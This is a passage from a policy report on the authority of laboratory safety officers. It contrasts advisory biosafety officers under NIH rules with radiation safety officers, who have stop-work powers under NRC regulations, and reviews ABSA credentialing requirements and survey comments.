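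Gillum also had more mundane knowledge. He studied the floor plans of the university's BSL-3 laboratory for work on anthrax and plague, and spent hours with the people who ran the building's steam, drains and emergency power. When a steam pipe burst in the ceiling, he knew how to shut it off quickly. He called grocery stores for dry ice to keep the samples frozen when an ice storm cut the power for a week. The university's computer staff did not want to go through the background checks needed to enter the laboratory, so he learned to reprogram the electronic locks and change their batteries himself.

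This kind of knowledge strengthens the case for an insider, but it also suggests that even a new officer who knows the Guidelines very well may take years to become effective. Gillum acknowledges that his evidence is his own career, but it agrees with what Huising found about the health physicists.

The officer also has to find out what the institution possesses. When the government began to regulate select agents in 2002, biosafety officers across the country asked researchers to look through their freezers. At New Hampshire the search turned up anthrax, plague, tularemia and ricin, among others. Gillum doubts that anyone would otherwise have known they were all on campus.

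The new rules also tested his dual accountability. He had to tell colleagues in the microbiology department that their nationality now barred them from select agent work. He thought this was unjust but applied the rule. Many researchers destroyed their samples and ended their projects rather than comply with the new rules.

Gillum learned about the lenient treatment of tenured professors, and about who can really close a laboratory, in a class he took with the biosafety officer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst as a graduate student. The class also discussed acting through the committee. An officer who confronts a famous professor alone risks turning a safety problem into a personal dispute, which the professor is likely to win. The committee also has leverage, because the professor needs its approval for the next experiment. But it protects the officer imperfectly, because many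 of its members are the professor's colleagues, as Adelman was at Virginia Tech.

### What biosafety professionals told ABSA

Gillum is one officer, and a successful one. ABSA International (2026) gave a wider range of opinion in a letter to NIH on 16 March, five months before the draft policy came out. The association had surveyed biosafety professionals in 2025 and 2026 about how NIH should change its rules.

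ABSA's own requests were moderate. It asked NIH to define the officer's role clearly and to set standards for the authority and funding of biosafety oversight, comparable to those for the committees that review research on animals and on human participants. Its recommendations do not mention stop-work authority or protection from dismissal.

Many of the survey responses, which ABSA attached without names, are blunter. They are individual comments, some with a count of "likes", and are not a representative sample. People who feel ignored at work have more reason to write than people who are content. Some comments also appear twice in nearly the same words, so counting them would mislead. The comments are most useful as descriptions of what can go wrong.

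**Authority.** The person whose comment got the most likes (12) wanted biosafety committees to have the same leverage as the animal and human research committees, so that they would have "teeth". Another person gave an example of such leverage from animal research, where an institution can bar a scientist who breaks the rules from working with animals, temporarily or indefinitely.

A comment with 10 likes warned NIH against exempting too much low-risk research. The writer's colleagues already struggled to get scientists to respect BSL-1 practices unless they could point to the NIH Guidelines. The standard federal manual on laboratory biosafety did not help, because the scientists knew it was not a regulation. This is good evidence that an outside rule helps a biosafety officer even when the outside body never visits. Removing a rule for low-risk experiments may save paperwork, but it also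 takes away a reason for safety practices that scientists accept.

The most serious complaints are about managers who overrule their officers. One proposal was to bar institutions by law from declaring their own facilities safe after the officer has flagged a problem, and to require outside approval before work resumes after a major breach. Another was for NIH to intervene directly, with unannounced audits, when managers suppress an officer's finding of a hazard. These proposals would supply much of what the Guidelines lack, but the two comments containing them share the unusual phrase "mystery agents" and make similar arguments about production, so they may well come from one person at one company. The first comment received one like. The comments show that at least one professional considers the problem real, but not that it is common.

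**Resources.** NIH's 1979 monograph allowed institutions to give the officer's duties to someone with other responsibilities, and according to Gillum, smaller institutions may still use a researcher or a general safety employee. One respondent objected to employers who "volunteer" staff for safety roles as a secondary task. Another described programmes with "skeletal" budgets, limited executive support and patchy cooperation from academics, and thought the biosafety programme carries most of the liability with too little authority to get the resources it needs. A third wanted NIH to require institutions to set money aside for oversight, and to fine them instead of threatening their grants.

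**Conflicts of interest.** One officer had moved from defence research to a university ten years earlier and was shocked by the change. In defence work the rules were strict, and breaking them sometimes had immediate consequences. At the university, breaking the rules had almost no consequences unless someone was in obvious danger. The officer blamed having the same executive hand out grant money, recruit star scientists and oversee compliance. Such an executive has an incentive to find that everything is in order. Critics see the same conflict at NIH.

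Another respondent noticed that nearly all the biosafety professionals in NIH's consultation spoke for themselves rather than for their institutions. The respondent took this as a sign that university leaders were not engaged and a reason to give officers and committees more authority. That may be right, but the professionals may also have commented personally because employees often need permission to speak for an institution and a personal comment is quicker to send.

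Some people did not want the officer to have more power. One thought the current level of local and NIH oversight was about right. Another warned that anyone who makes decisions about dangerous microbes needs practical experience with them, and that giving authority to people without it would add bureaucracy rather than safety.

### Adviser or police officer

The main argument for keeping the officer an adviser is that scientists may be less open with an enforcer, the same argument Barkley made for local committees. While Gillum was managing a review committee, a researcher left part of a plague project off the registration forms. The omission was discovered only because someone asked questions. Scientists who see the officer as police may answer such questions as briefly as they can.

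Some universities design their inspections with this in mind. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Laboratory Inspections* describes the university's scheduled inspections as "collaborative". They take place at least once a year, and the PI or a deputy must be present to join the conversation. A laboratory that knows the date can tidy up, so these inspections lose the surprise that Braithwaite's drug company valued in its own. But the inspector hears the scientists explain why they work as they do, and the scientists can ask about problems that the inspector might miss.

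Gillum's own proposals also favour an advisory role for biosafety officers. He wants better training, more sharing of data about risks, and a formal place for biosafety professionals on the committees that write government rules, but he does not ask for more power to close laboratories.

Advice is weak in that a scientist can ignore it. One of ABSA's respondents had worked with laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps enforce the select agent rules, and with unregistered ones. The respondent found the registered laboratories safer and attributed this to the CDC's visits. The comparison is informal, and laboratories that handle select agents may be more careful for other reasons, including the danger of the work. Still, it matches the former defence researcher's experience that people comply more when there are consequences for not complying.

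The two roles are more compatible than the labels suggest, and Huising's health physicists combined them. An officer can insist on an unpopular precaution and stay on good terms with a laboratory if the laboratory can see that the demand comes from somewhere else. The officer can say "NIH requires it" or "the committee decided". Gillum learned in a class to use the committee this way, and the respondent who feared losing the NIH Guidelines relied on them for the same purpose.

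The draft policy's delegated review could weaken the protection officers get when a committee makes the decisions. The biosafety officer is an obvious choice to approve lower-risk projects alone, since he or she already knows the laboratories. ABSA suggested much the same for its lowest tier of risk. Officers would have the power to decide on projects for the first time under NIH's rules, but a refusal of a professor's project would again come from one person. The draft lets a reviewer pass a project to the full committee, and a prudent officer would probably do so whenever a refusal seemed likely to cause trouble.

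## The radiation safety officer

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) legally requires a hospital to give its radiation safety officer (RSO) the authority to halt work, whereas a biosafety officer can halt an experiment only if the university has chosen to grant that power.

### The licence

The rules cover by-product material, which nuclear processes create, make radioactive or leave behind as waste. More than 20 million patients a year in the United States undergo procedures that involve it, according to the NRC's *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing*, a proposal to rewrite the medical rules. Universities use by-product material in research, and industrial radiographers use it to look for flaws inside metal parts.

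These users need a licence, as hospitals do, unless they have only small exempt quantities such as those in smoke detectors. Agreement States, which have taken over this role from the NRC, regulate most licensees. In May 2026 the NRC (2026) counted about 2,700 specific licences of its own and about 20,000 licensees in 40 Agreement States. Indiana became the 41st in September.

The NRC requires the states' programmes to be compatible with its own, and some states copy its wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 32* repeats the federal text on the officer's duties almost exactly.

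A hospital generally needs a licence amendment to change its radiation safety officer, so if the officer resigns in protest, it can't simply give the title to any available manager.

### Section 35.24, clause by clause

The officer's position rests mainly on 10 CFR 35.24, a section of the NRC's rules on the medical use of radioactive material. The text on FindLaw has paragraphs (a) to (h).

Paragraph (a) requires managers to approve in writing every licence application, certain changes to the radiation protection programme, and every doctor, pharmacist or physicist who will work with the material in an authorised role. Executives would struggle to argue later that they had left radiation to the specialists.

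Under paragraph (b), management appoints the RSO, who agrees in writing to be responsible for implementing the programme. As licensee, the hospital must then ensure, "through the Radiation Safety Officer", that staff follow its procedures and the law, so the legal duty belongs to the hospital. Management may also appoint associate officers. The RSO can give them tasks but can't delegate the responsibility. The NRC proposed the associate role in *Medical Use of Byproduct Material* (2014) so that more people could qualify as officers and vouch for new ones.

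Under paragraphs (c) and (d) of section 35.24, a hospital may use a temporary officer during an absence for up to 60 days a year if it notifies the NRC. A temporary officer must meet the same training requirements as a permanent one, and the hospital may appoint several if no one person is qualified for all its uses of the material. Management can choose its officer and replace one it dislikes, and section 35.24 doesn't require the NRC's consent to a dismissal, but management can't leave the post empty or fill it with someone unqualified.

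Paragraph (e) requires the hospital to set out the officer's authority, duties and responsibilities in writing, which gives the officer a document to show if anyone disputes who is in charge. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs* requires the hospital to keep this document and the officer's signed agreement for as long as the licence lasts.

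Paragraph (f) requires some hospitals to have a radiation safety committee. A hospital needs one if its licence covers two or more types of higher-risk use, such as radioactive drugs for therapy and sources that doctors implant in the body. The members must include:

- an authorised user for each type of use, meaning a doctor with permission to use the material on patients
- the RSO
- a representative of the nursing service
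- a manager who is neither an authorised user nor the RSO

The committee oversees all uses of the material under the licence. Unlike a biosafety committee, it needs no members from outside the institution.

Paragraph (g) contains the stop-work authority. It requires the hospital to give the officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to identify radiation safety problems; initiate, recommend or provide corrective actions; stop unsafe operations; and verify that the corrections have been made.

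This paragraph of the regulation requires the hospital to give the officer authority, so an officer's authority over a department head comes from the hospital, through the written statement, and not directly from the regulation. The NRC backs that authority, because a hospital that gives its officer too little has violated the regulation.

Section 35.24 lets an RSO stop an "unsafe" operation, a term it does not define. This is a lower threshold than the imminent danger that NIST's policy requires. But NIST's policy is clearer about who decides when work can resume. Under section 35.24, the RSO is expected to verify the correction, but the section does not explicitly require work to wait until then.

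Paragraph (h) requires records of management's approvals, the officer's appointment and the written duties. It does not require a record of each time the officer stopped work or tried to, which makes it hard for anyone outside the hospital to find out how often officers use this power.

### Who may hold the post

The training rule, 10 CFR 35.50, offers several routes into the job. The text on FindLaw includes these:

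- **Board certification.** The candidate holds a certificate from a specialty board that the NRC or an Agreement State recognises. One kind of certificate requires a science or engineering degree, five years' experience in health physics and an examination. Another requires a master's degree or doctorate in physics or a related subject, two years in medical physics and an examination.
- **Training and supervised work.** The candidate completes 200 hours of classroom and laboratory training and a year of full-time work under an existing RSO. An existing officer must then attest in writing that the candidate can do the job independently.
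- **An existing role.** The candidate is already a certified medical physicist, or a licence already names them as an authorised user, medical physicist or nuclear pharmacist. They also need experience with the radiation safety of similar uses.

Whichever way candidates qualify, they must have training in the radiation safety, regulations and emergency procedures that apply to the hospital's own uses of radioactive material. An officer with expertise in diagnostic scans may not qualify to oversee a machine that treats tumours.

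Biosafety credentials are voluntary, but in radiation safety a professional board's certificate can satisfy a legal requirement. That requirement helps an officer who disagrees with a senior doctor, because the hospital can't easily find a more compliant replacement who also qualifies.

### Research under a broad licence

Section 35.24 covers only medical use. A university whose scientists use many radioactive materials may instead hold a licence of broad scope, which lets it approve individual projects and users itself. The rules are in Part 33, which the eCFR's *Specific Licenses of Broad Scope* reproduces. It has three types of licence:

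| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the licensee may hold | Materials and quantities that the licence specifies, usually large | Listed materials, up to a set limit for each | Listed materials, up to a lower limit for each |
| Who reviews the safety of each new use | Radiation safety committee | Safety officer | The licensee, under its own controls |
| Who may use or supervise the material | People the committee approves | People the officer approves | People with a relevant degree, or equivalent, and 40 hours of training |
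| Safety officer | Required | Required | Not required |

A Type B or Type C licensee with several materials adds up the fraction of each limit that it uses, and the total may not exceed one. A laboratory that holds 60% of its limit for one isotope can hold at most 40% of its limit for another.

A Type B officer personally approves each use and each user. Section 35.24 does not require a hospital to give its officer that much control over who starts work. At a large Type A institution, the committee has that control. Both types must have an officer who is "available for advice and assistance", which is much closer to NIH's idea of a biosafety officer. Part 33 does not require these licensees to let the officer stop unsafe operations, but the NRC can add conditions to a licence, and a university can grant the power itself.

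Part 33 does not by itself permit the medical use of radioactive material, so a university with a teaching hospital must also meet the medical rules. Its radiation safety officer could have federally guaranteed authority to stop work in the hospital but only an advisory role under Part 33 in the chemistry building.

### Personal liability and protection

Under its *Deliberate misconduct* rule, 10 CFR 30.10, the NRC can take action against a radiation officer personally as well as against the institution. The NIH Guidelines create no such risk for biosafety officers. The rule prohibits a licensee's employees and many of its contractors from deliberately causing the licensee to break a regulation or a licence condition. It also prohibits them from deliberately giving the NRC or the licensee information they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC.

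An omission counts as deliberate misconduct if it is intentional and the person knows that it would cause a violation. This could cover an officer who finds a problem and decides to ignore it, but not one who misses it through carelessness.

The NRC has ended or interrupted the careers of individual officers. In 2015 it issued an order against Dr Bradley Bastow, the RSO at a medical practice called Cardiology II, for what it described as continued non-compliance. The order barred him from serving as an RSO until he demonstrated his training and his commitment to following the rules. An earlier order, *In the Matter of Mr. Kenneth J. Vandiver* (2008), went further and barred Vandiver from all NRC-licensed activities with immediate effect. He had stopped being the RSO at Alaska Industrial X-Ray the previous November and was working there as a radiographer, so the order covered his new job as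 well as his old one.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also penalize managers personally. David Huey, a former manager at Titan Inspections, told a radiographer to do a job without the second qualified person that the rules required. The NRC's *In the Matter of David Huey* (2025) barred him from NRC-licensed activities for three years.

The NRC also forbids retaliation. Its *Employee protection* rule, 10 CFR 19.20, prohibits licensees from discriminating against employees for protected activities under many parts of the NRC's rules, including the general rules on by-product material. A parallel rule for nuclear reactors, also titled *Employee protection*, defines discrimination to include dismissal and changes to pay or working conditions. Protected activities include giving information about alleged violations to the NRC or to the employer, so an employee does not have to go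 outside the organisation to gain protection. The Department of Labor hears complaints and can order an employer to reinstate someone and make up lost pay.

The ban applies only if the employer acted because of the protected activity. A hospital can still dismiss an officer for poor work, and the two sides may disagree about the real reason. An officer who wins could wait a long time for the result.

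The rules on misconduct and retaliation both encourage a radiation safety officer to report violations. An officer who knowingly lets a violation continue may be barred from the job wherever the NRC regulates it, while one who reports it is legally protected from retaliation. The officer can explain this to an angry colleague, who may then realise that the misconduct rule applies to him too.

### A disagreement on a Friday afternoon

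Suppose that on a Friday afternoon, an RSO finds staff preparing doses of a radioactive cancer drug without measuring each dose's radioactivity. Their instrument is away for repair, so they have been estimating from the volume in the syringe. NRC rules require the hospital to determine and record the activity of each dose before a patient receives it. Four patients are waiting. The department head, a senior doctor, says that the estimates are always close and that cancelling would distress people who have travelled a long way.

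If the hospital has given the officer the authority that section 35.24 requires, she can tell the staff to stop immediately, without a committee vote, an executive's permission, or proof that anyone's life is in immediate danger. A prudent officer would also send management a short written account. This would inform her employer of a violation, which is a protected activity, and leave a record that the rules do not otherwise require.

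The department head can appeal to management or solve the problem by borrowing an instrument. He can't make the practice acceptable by rewriting the department's procedure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiation protection program changes*, a hospital may revise its programme without NRC approval only if the RSO and management both approve the revision and it complies with the regulations. If the department head tells the staff to carry on, knowing they are breaking the rule, he risks the kind of order that Huey received.

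Management is harder to deal with, because section 35.24 sets out no procedure for appealing the officer's decision and the executives who would hear an appeal are her employers. If they order the unmeasured treatments to go ahead, the hospital breaks the rule on doses and has probably also failed to give her sufficient authority. She can call the NRC or the state regulator, which can investigate and penalise the hospital, but an inspector is unlikely to arrive before the patients have been treated. Section 35.24 does not require her to tell the regulator that management overruled her, whereas Braithwaite's proposal would have required compliance directors to do so.

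On Monday the radiation safety committee, if the hospital has one, can discuss what went wrong. The officer sits on the committee, and the department head may too. The officer still has to check that the repaired instrument works and that the staff are using it.

If she gives in on Friday and signs records that contain invented measurements, she herself breaks the misconduct rule, which forbids knowingly giving false information to the licensee.

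Her case is strong because the staff are breaking a specific rule. Suppose instead that they measure every dose correctly and stay well within the legal exposure limits, but stand closer to the material than they need to. Whether this is "unsafe" is a matter of judgement. Management could side with the department head in good faith, and the NRC might agree with management.

A research laboratory would handle the dispute differently. Under a Type A licence, the committee must approve anyone who uses the material or supervises its use. The officer could ask the committee to withdraw a scientist's approval, which would be effective but slower than stopping the work herself. If the university had itself given her the authority to stop work, she could do so on Friday and take the matter to the committee afterwards.

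### Where the officer's position is weak

The officer signs an agreement to be responsible for the programme, but the licensee remains liable for it. In a case from Carlisle, Pennsylvania, the NRC (1995) proposed a civil penalty against the licensee under an earlier version of the rule that licensees must ensure safety through the RSO. The licensee admitted the violation and asked the NRC to reduce or cancel the penalty. Keeping the licensee liable is mostly good for officers, because managers who can't pass the legal duty to an employee have a reason to listen. But the officer, having signed the agreement, is still an obvious person to blame inside the hospital.

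Management also sets the officer's pay, staffing and equipment budget. Section 35.24 requires that the officer have sufficient time and resources, which NIH's paragraphs on the biosafety officer do not, and an officer can cite this requirement in a budget meeting. But the section sets no minimum number of hours or staff. An officer with too little time to inspect may never find the operation that needs stopping, and stop-work authority is then of little use. The later failures at NIST's Boulder site and the Philadelphia veterans' hospital happened in licensed programmes.

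The radiation safety officer may also have a different main job. Section 35.24 does not require a full-time officer, and section 35.50 allows an authorised user to take the post. One person may apply for both roles at once on a new medical licence. In a small clinic, the doctor who gives patients the radioactive drug may therefore also be responsible for checking that their own work is safe.

One practical reason for allowing this is that many small licensees might struggle to pay a separate officer. The NRC estimates that 1,275 of the roughly 4,250 licensees affected by its medical proposal are small entities. A doctor who holds both roles may also know the work better than a visiting specialist would. But that doctor largely lacks the independence that makes the stop-work power useful in a large hospital, and doesn't need formal authority to stop their own work.

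Ownership can create the same difficulty. Mark Ficek, the president and owner of Mattingly Testing Services, had also served as its RSO. The NRC's *In the Matter of Mark M. Ficek* (2010) barred him from NRC-licensed activities. One case can't show that combining the roles causes misconduct, but an owner who is also the RSO has no manager to report a problem to, so only the regulator, or an employee willing to contact it, can provide a check.

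### The NRC's rewriting of its rules

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to review and revise all its regulations. The proposal for the medical rules came out on 27 July 2026, and the NRC accepted comments until 10 September. It would keep the officer's stop-work authority but change several provisions around it:

| | Rules in force | Proposal of July 2026 |
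|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop unsafe operations | Hospital must provide it | No change |
| Temporary officer | Up to 60 days a year | Up to 120 days a year |
| Nurse on the radiation safety committee | Required | Optional |
| Uses that count towards needing a committee | Listed higher-risk uses | Also newer technologies that require a doctor's written order for each dose |
| Training of doctors for diagnostic work | Not among the officer's listed tasks | Officer must have the authority and resources to verify it |
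| Applying to be both RSO and authorised user | On a new medical licence | On any medical licence |

The NRC argues that 60 days is often too short to recruit and appoint a new officer, especially in rural or specialised settings. That seems reasonable, and the temporary officer would still have to be qualified. The nursing seat would become optional because nurses are often not involved now that many patients receive these treatments as outpatients.

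The new task of checking doctors' training matters more. Hospitals would no longer need a licence amendment to add an authorised user for diagnostic work. The RSO would verify the doctor's training instead. The NRC justifies this change by the lower risk of diagnostic procedures, but the change would move a check from the regulator to an employee of the hospital that wants the doctor to start. An RSO who rejected a doctor's training would have to defend the decision to the people who had just recruited that doctor.

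Doctors who are authorised users can already become RSOs, so broadening the dual role would change less than it first appears to. It would still make it easier for one person to hold both posts.

A separate proposal, published by the NRC in May 2026, would create a new kind of general licence for some diagnostic medical uses. Users would register, pay a fee and certify that they understood the requirements, instead of applying for a specific licence. The regulator now examines the officer's training when a clinic applies for a specific licence, so clinics that chose the new route might avoid that examination. The May proposal would not amend Part 33. Its main changes to Part 30, which contains the misconduct rule, concern a definition and the money that licensees set aside for decommissioning.

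The NRC amended the retaliation rule slightly on 30 March 2026, the same day it published Part 53, a new set of rules for reactors. The ban on retaliation now also covers protected activities under Part 53.

A change outside the medical rules may have the greatest effect on an officer's daily arguments. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reported in July that the NRC wanted to drop ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), a 50-year-old principle that requires licensees to reduce radiation doses where they reasonably can, even if the doses are already below the legal limit.

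In the second version of the Friday dispute, where staff stand too close to the material, ALARA is the officer's best argument. Without it, she could still recommend that they step back, but the department head could reply that they were within the limit and the law required nothing more. The ABSA respondent who worried about losing the NIH Guidelines for low-risk research feared much the same thing. An officer can lose authority if the outside rule behind a request disappears, even if she keeps all her formal powers.

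These changes were still proposals in the autumn of 2026. The executive order set a deadline of 23 November for the final rules, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, listed expected dates of 17 February 2027 for the general radiation protection rule and 31 March 2027 for the medical rule. Because states such as Illinois have written the officer's role into their own regulations, many hospitals would see a change only after their state amended its rules too.

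## ABSA credentials for biosafety professionals

NIH lets a university choose its own biosafety officer without requiring specific training, whereas a hospital must show a regulator that its radiation safety officer is qualified. Some biosafety officers still earn a credential from ABSA International, the profession's association, to show employers their experience and knowledge.

*A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, by Kruse and Barbeito, dates the first conference of American biosafety specialists to 1955. The association itself dates from 1984, according to ChABSA, an affiliate that members around Chesapeake Bay founded three years later. Now called ABSA International, it is a non-profit that runs courses and an annual conference, publishes the journal *Applied Biosafety*, and has ties with more than 20 other biosafety associations. It had about 2,000 members in 2018,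 according to eLife Ambassadors' *Biosafety & Biosecurity Conference*, an entry in an online catalogue of scientific meetings.

### Registered and certified professionals

ABSA offers two credentials, the Registered Biosafety Professional (RBP) and the Certified Biological Safety Professional (CBSP). RBP applicants send evidence of their education and experience to a board of ABSA members, which decides whether it is sufficient. CBSP applicants go through a similar review and must then pass an examination. Neither credential is required for the other, according to ABSA International's *Credentialing Evaluation FAQ* (2023), and many people hold both.

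ABSA International's *Registered Biological Safety Professional (RBP)* requires applicants to describe each job in their own words and state what percentage of it was biosafety. The board can lower the percentage if the description doesn't support it. Applicants must also have passed a college course called "Microbiology" or "Molecular Biology" and provide three references, including one from their current employer. The employer reference could be awkward for an officer who has fallen out with management over a safety problem.

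The experience has to involve managing a biosafety programme. Developing and delivering a training programme counts, as does advising the biosafety committee and approving risk assessments for the whole site as an officer. Only giving the training, or being an ordinary committee member, is not enough. At most half of the required experience may come from jobs that consist only of inspection or compliance.

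This is a sensible way to identify people who could run a programme, but it gives less credit for the chores that earned Huising's health physicists their authority. An officer could build a strong application while spending little time in laboratories.

ABSA's public list of credential holders, *Professional Credentials in Biosafety*, had about 630 names at the end of November 2026. About 240 held the CBSP, with or without the RBP. Gillum, who is listed as an RBP, wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the United States has only a few thousand biosafety officers. If that means 3,000, at most about a fifth of them have a credential. The true share is probably lower, because the list includes retired people and ABSA has members abroad.

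### The examination

In 1995 ABSA and the American Society for Microbiology agreed to develop a certification in biological safety under the society's national registry of microbiologists. Candidates first took the certification examination in 1997, and ABSA took over its development in 2019, according to an older edition of ABSA International's *Certified Biological Safety Professional (CBSP)*. The microbiology society kept its own title for specialists on its registry.

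ABSA now sets the entry rules, writes the questions, runs the examination and sells preparation courses. Separate boards review applications and develop the examination, and after each round the examiners and a test analyst exclude from the score any questions that performed badly. But no outside body has to agree that the standard is high enough, although the microbiologists once did.

The current edition of ABSA International's *Certified Biological Safety Professional (CBSP)* sets the fees at $175 for the application and $575 for each exam attempt. Candidates get three attempts, at most one a year. In mid-2026 the examiners were updating the questions and looking for ways to cover biosecurity (the prevention of theft and misuse) more clearly, according to ABSA International's *ABSA Update* (2026).

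### How long it takes to qualify

ABSA measures experience in month-equivalents, each equal to a month of full-time biosafety work. People who spend only part of their time on biosafety earn a fraction of a month-equivalent each month. Since 1 July 2025, both credentials have required 72 month-equivalents with a bachelor's degree, 54 with a master's and 36 with a PhD.

The time needed is the required number of months divided by the share of working time spent on biosafety. ABSA International's *Professional Credentials in Biosafety*, a summary of the 2025 changes, gives the example of a person who spends half their time on biosafety and earns half a month-equivalent each month. At that rate, a bachelor's graduate would need twelve years and a PhD graduate six.

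However, ABSA's current instructions rule out that example for anyone whose full-time job is evenly split. Biosafety must make up at least 51% of each job that an applicant lists, and ABSA specifically tells CBSP applicants not to report 50%. The time needed therefore rises gradually as the biosafety share falls, until it reaches a cliff:

| Share of a full-time job spent on biosafety | Bachelor's degree | Master's degree | PhD |
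|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 years | 4.5 years | 3 years |
| 75% | 8 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 51% | 11.8 years | 8.8 years | 5.9 years |
| 50% or less | Does not qualify | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |

Someone who works half the usual hours but only on biosafety seems to be in a better position. ABSA reduces credit for part-time RBP applicants in proportion to their hours, so a bachelor's graduate in such a job could presumably qualify after twelve years. The cutoff mostly affects people at small institutions who combine biosafety with research or general safety work. Under the 2023 RBP rules, ABSA would have counted two years of an evenly split job as one year of experience.

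The 2025 changes made the RBP slower to earn for most graduates and the CBSP quicker for some. Previously, a bachelor's graduate needed 60 month-equivalents for the RBP. For the CBSP, a bachelor's graduate with little microbiology also had to have spent more than half their time on biosafety in 15 of the last 20 years. ABSA wanted to reduce confusion and reinforce the idea that the credentials are equivalent, with the RBP emphasising programme oversight and the CBSP confirming knowledge by examination.

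CBSP applicants also need more microbiology courses, from 6 semester hours with a bachelor's degree to 30 with a PhD. The RBP is open to people without a bachelor's degree if they have 120 month-equivalents of work (ten years full-time) and have passed the required course.

ABSA counts at most 10% of the time laboratory scientists spend handling dangerous microbes towards the RBP, so five years of this work earn at most six months of credit. Knowing how to work safely with a virus is useful to an officer, but the officer's job is to oversee perhaps a hundred other people who work with it.

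### Keeping a credential

ABSA International's *Credentialing Maintenance (CM) Program Guide* requires holders of either credential to earn 40 points in each five-year cycle. At least 15 must come from continuing education, which includes courses, conferences, presentations and publications.

An officer who works mainly on biosafety earns two points a year for doing the job and one for belonging to ABSA, or 15 over the five-year cycle. A full day at an approved course or conference earns one point, so five days a year would supply the remaining 25. Writing a book on biosafety without a co-author earns five points.

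ABSA audits a random 10% of the worksheets on which holders claim their points. Holders who ignore an audit lose the right to use their title. A CBSP without enough points can retake the examination, while an RBP can accept a one-year suspension and make up the missing points, plus eight more. In mid-2026 the responsible board reported that, of 73 worksheets, it had approved 67, denied five and granted one extension.

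The points show that holders have stayed involved in the field. The points don't depend on whether holders' laboratories had fewer accidents or whether anyone followed their advice.

### What a credential does not provide

NIH's rules require neither credential, and no other US law appears to. An employer can appoint a biosafety officer who has neither, and an officer who loses a credential can keep working. By contrast, a radiation safety officer barred by the NRC must stop doing licensed work.

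Applicants who signed the June 2022 version of ABSA International's *Registered Biosafety Professional (RBP) Application* acknowledged that registration was "neither an endorsement nor affirmation by ABSA of my professional competency" and meant only that their credentials met ABSA's minimum requirements. ABSA has since replaced the form. In 2026 its president, Anne-Sophie Brocard, wrote that both credentials provide "important recognition of professional competence". The disclaimer was probably meant to protect ABSA from lawsuits, but it was also fair, because nobody watches the applicant work as part of the process.

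A credential gives an officer no power to stop an experiment and no protection from dismissal. It might still make an officer a little more independent, because someone with a recognised qualification can find another job more easily and so may be more willing to disagree with their current employer. This is plausible, but ABSA's material contains no evidence for it.

ABSA has an ethics statement but does not appear to have an enforceable ethics code. The statement lists six things members "should" do, such as avoid conflicts of interest, work only within their competence and provide information about risks. ABSA attaches no penalty to a breach, though it does threaten to revoke membership for harassment or bullying. At the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), a committee reviews alleged breaches of the conduct code and can recommend expulsion.

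Expulsion from ABSA would be a weak threat, since biosafety professionals don't need to be members to practise. A code of conduct could still help an officer who is being pressed to sign a false report. The officer could tell the manager that they would lose their credential for signing it, much as an officer can blame NIH for an unpopular precaution.

ABSA's credential pages cite no study showing that credentialed staff run safer programmes, and neither do the descriptions of the British and international schemes below. Such a study would be hard to do with existing records. One respondent to ABSA's survey on NIH policy complained that the relevant safety data are "dispersed and unpublished", and another wanted a fuller count of laboratory-acquired infections.

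Better records alone would not settle the question. Universities that hire credentialed officers may also spend more on equipment and training, which would make the credential look more useful than it is. They may also do more dangerous research, which would make it look less useful. A convincing study would have to compare institutions with similar work and budgets, or follow the same institutions before and after they hired a credentialed officer.

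### Whether to make credentials compulsory

In its March 2026 letter to NIH, ABSA International "strongly discourages" any policy that would require a biosafety officer to have a credential or an advanced degree. It gave several reasons:

- People often cannot get a credential until the middle of their careers.
- Some may be unable to afford one.
- A simple programme may not need a credentialed officer, especially if biosafety is only part of that person's job.
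- Institutions should be free to set requirements that suit their own research and local conditions.

ABSA's position is more credible because a compulsory credential would bring it more fees and influence. But ABSA also represents officers without credentials, who could lose their jobs if the credential became compulsory.

The argument about time is stronger than the one about money. An employer could easily pay the $150 RBP application fee, but it can't pay to shorten the six years of experience an applicant needs. ABSA's 51% rule makes the problem worse. If NIH required a credential, a small college whose safety manager spends a third of the week on biosafety could never get that person credentialed. It would have to hire someone else or pay a consultant.

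Few of the people ABSA surveyed asked outright for the opposite policy. One comment, which received one like, called for safety leadership roles to be "dedicated, credentialed positions" so that employers could not appoint unqualified staff. Another respondent wanted a biosafety professional to review all work with biological material, but that would not require a credential from ABSA.

The disagreement predates NIH's consultation. According to Gillum, one side thinks only experience teaches an officer how complicated a biosafety programme is, while the other thinks nobody is fully competent without passing a test and obtaining a certificate. ABSA's rules combine the two views, since even the CBSP requires years of experience.

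A government can require qualifications without making everyone hold the same credential. In radiation safety, the NRC accepts training and supervised work in place of a board certificate. Offering biosafety officers a similar choice would answer most of ABSA's objections, but someone would have to provide the supervised positions, and many institutions have only one officer or none.

### An ageing workforce

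Requirements for long experience matter more when many officers are close to retirement. In 2023 Gillum reported an estimate that 54% of biosafety professionals were over 50. He also cited one of the field's few surveys, which suggested six times as many officers were over 70 as under 30.

In a 2018 survey of ABSA members, nearly half had degrees in microbiology. Others had studied subjects including public health, engineering, veterinary science and architecture, and about a third listed their main field as "other". These figures are several years old and may not describe officers who never joined ABSA, but they suggest that requiring a particular degree would have excluded many people already in the profession.

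ABSA has started to look for ways to help newcomers. In 2026 a task force was studying a "more progressive" series of credentials that people could earn throughout their careers. Members of an ABSA interest group were also working with associations of public health laboratories and clinical pathologists to develop short courses with smaller credentials for laboratory staff.

### British and international schemes

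Britain already has credentials for people near the start of their careers. The Institute of Safety in Technology and Research (ISTR) runs the *Biosafety Accreditation Scheme*, which has two levels. A Biosafety Practitioner has completed an accredited course and has two years of relevant experience. A Biosafety Professional works full-time in the field and has submitted a portfolio covering five years.

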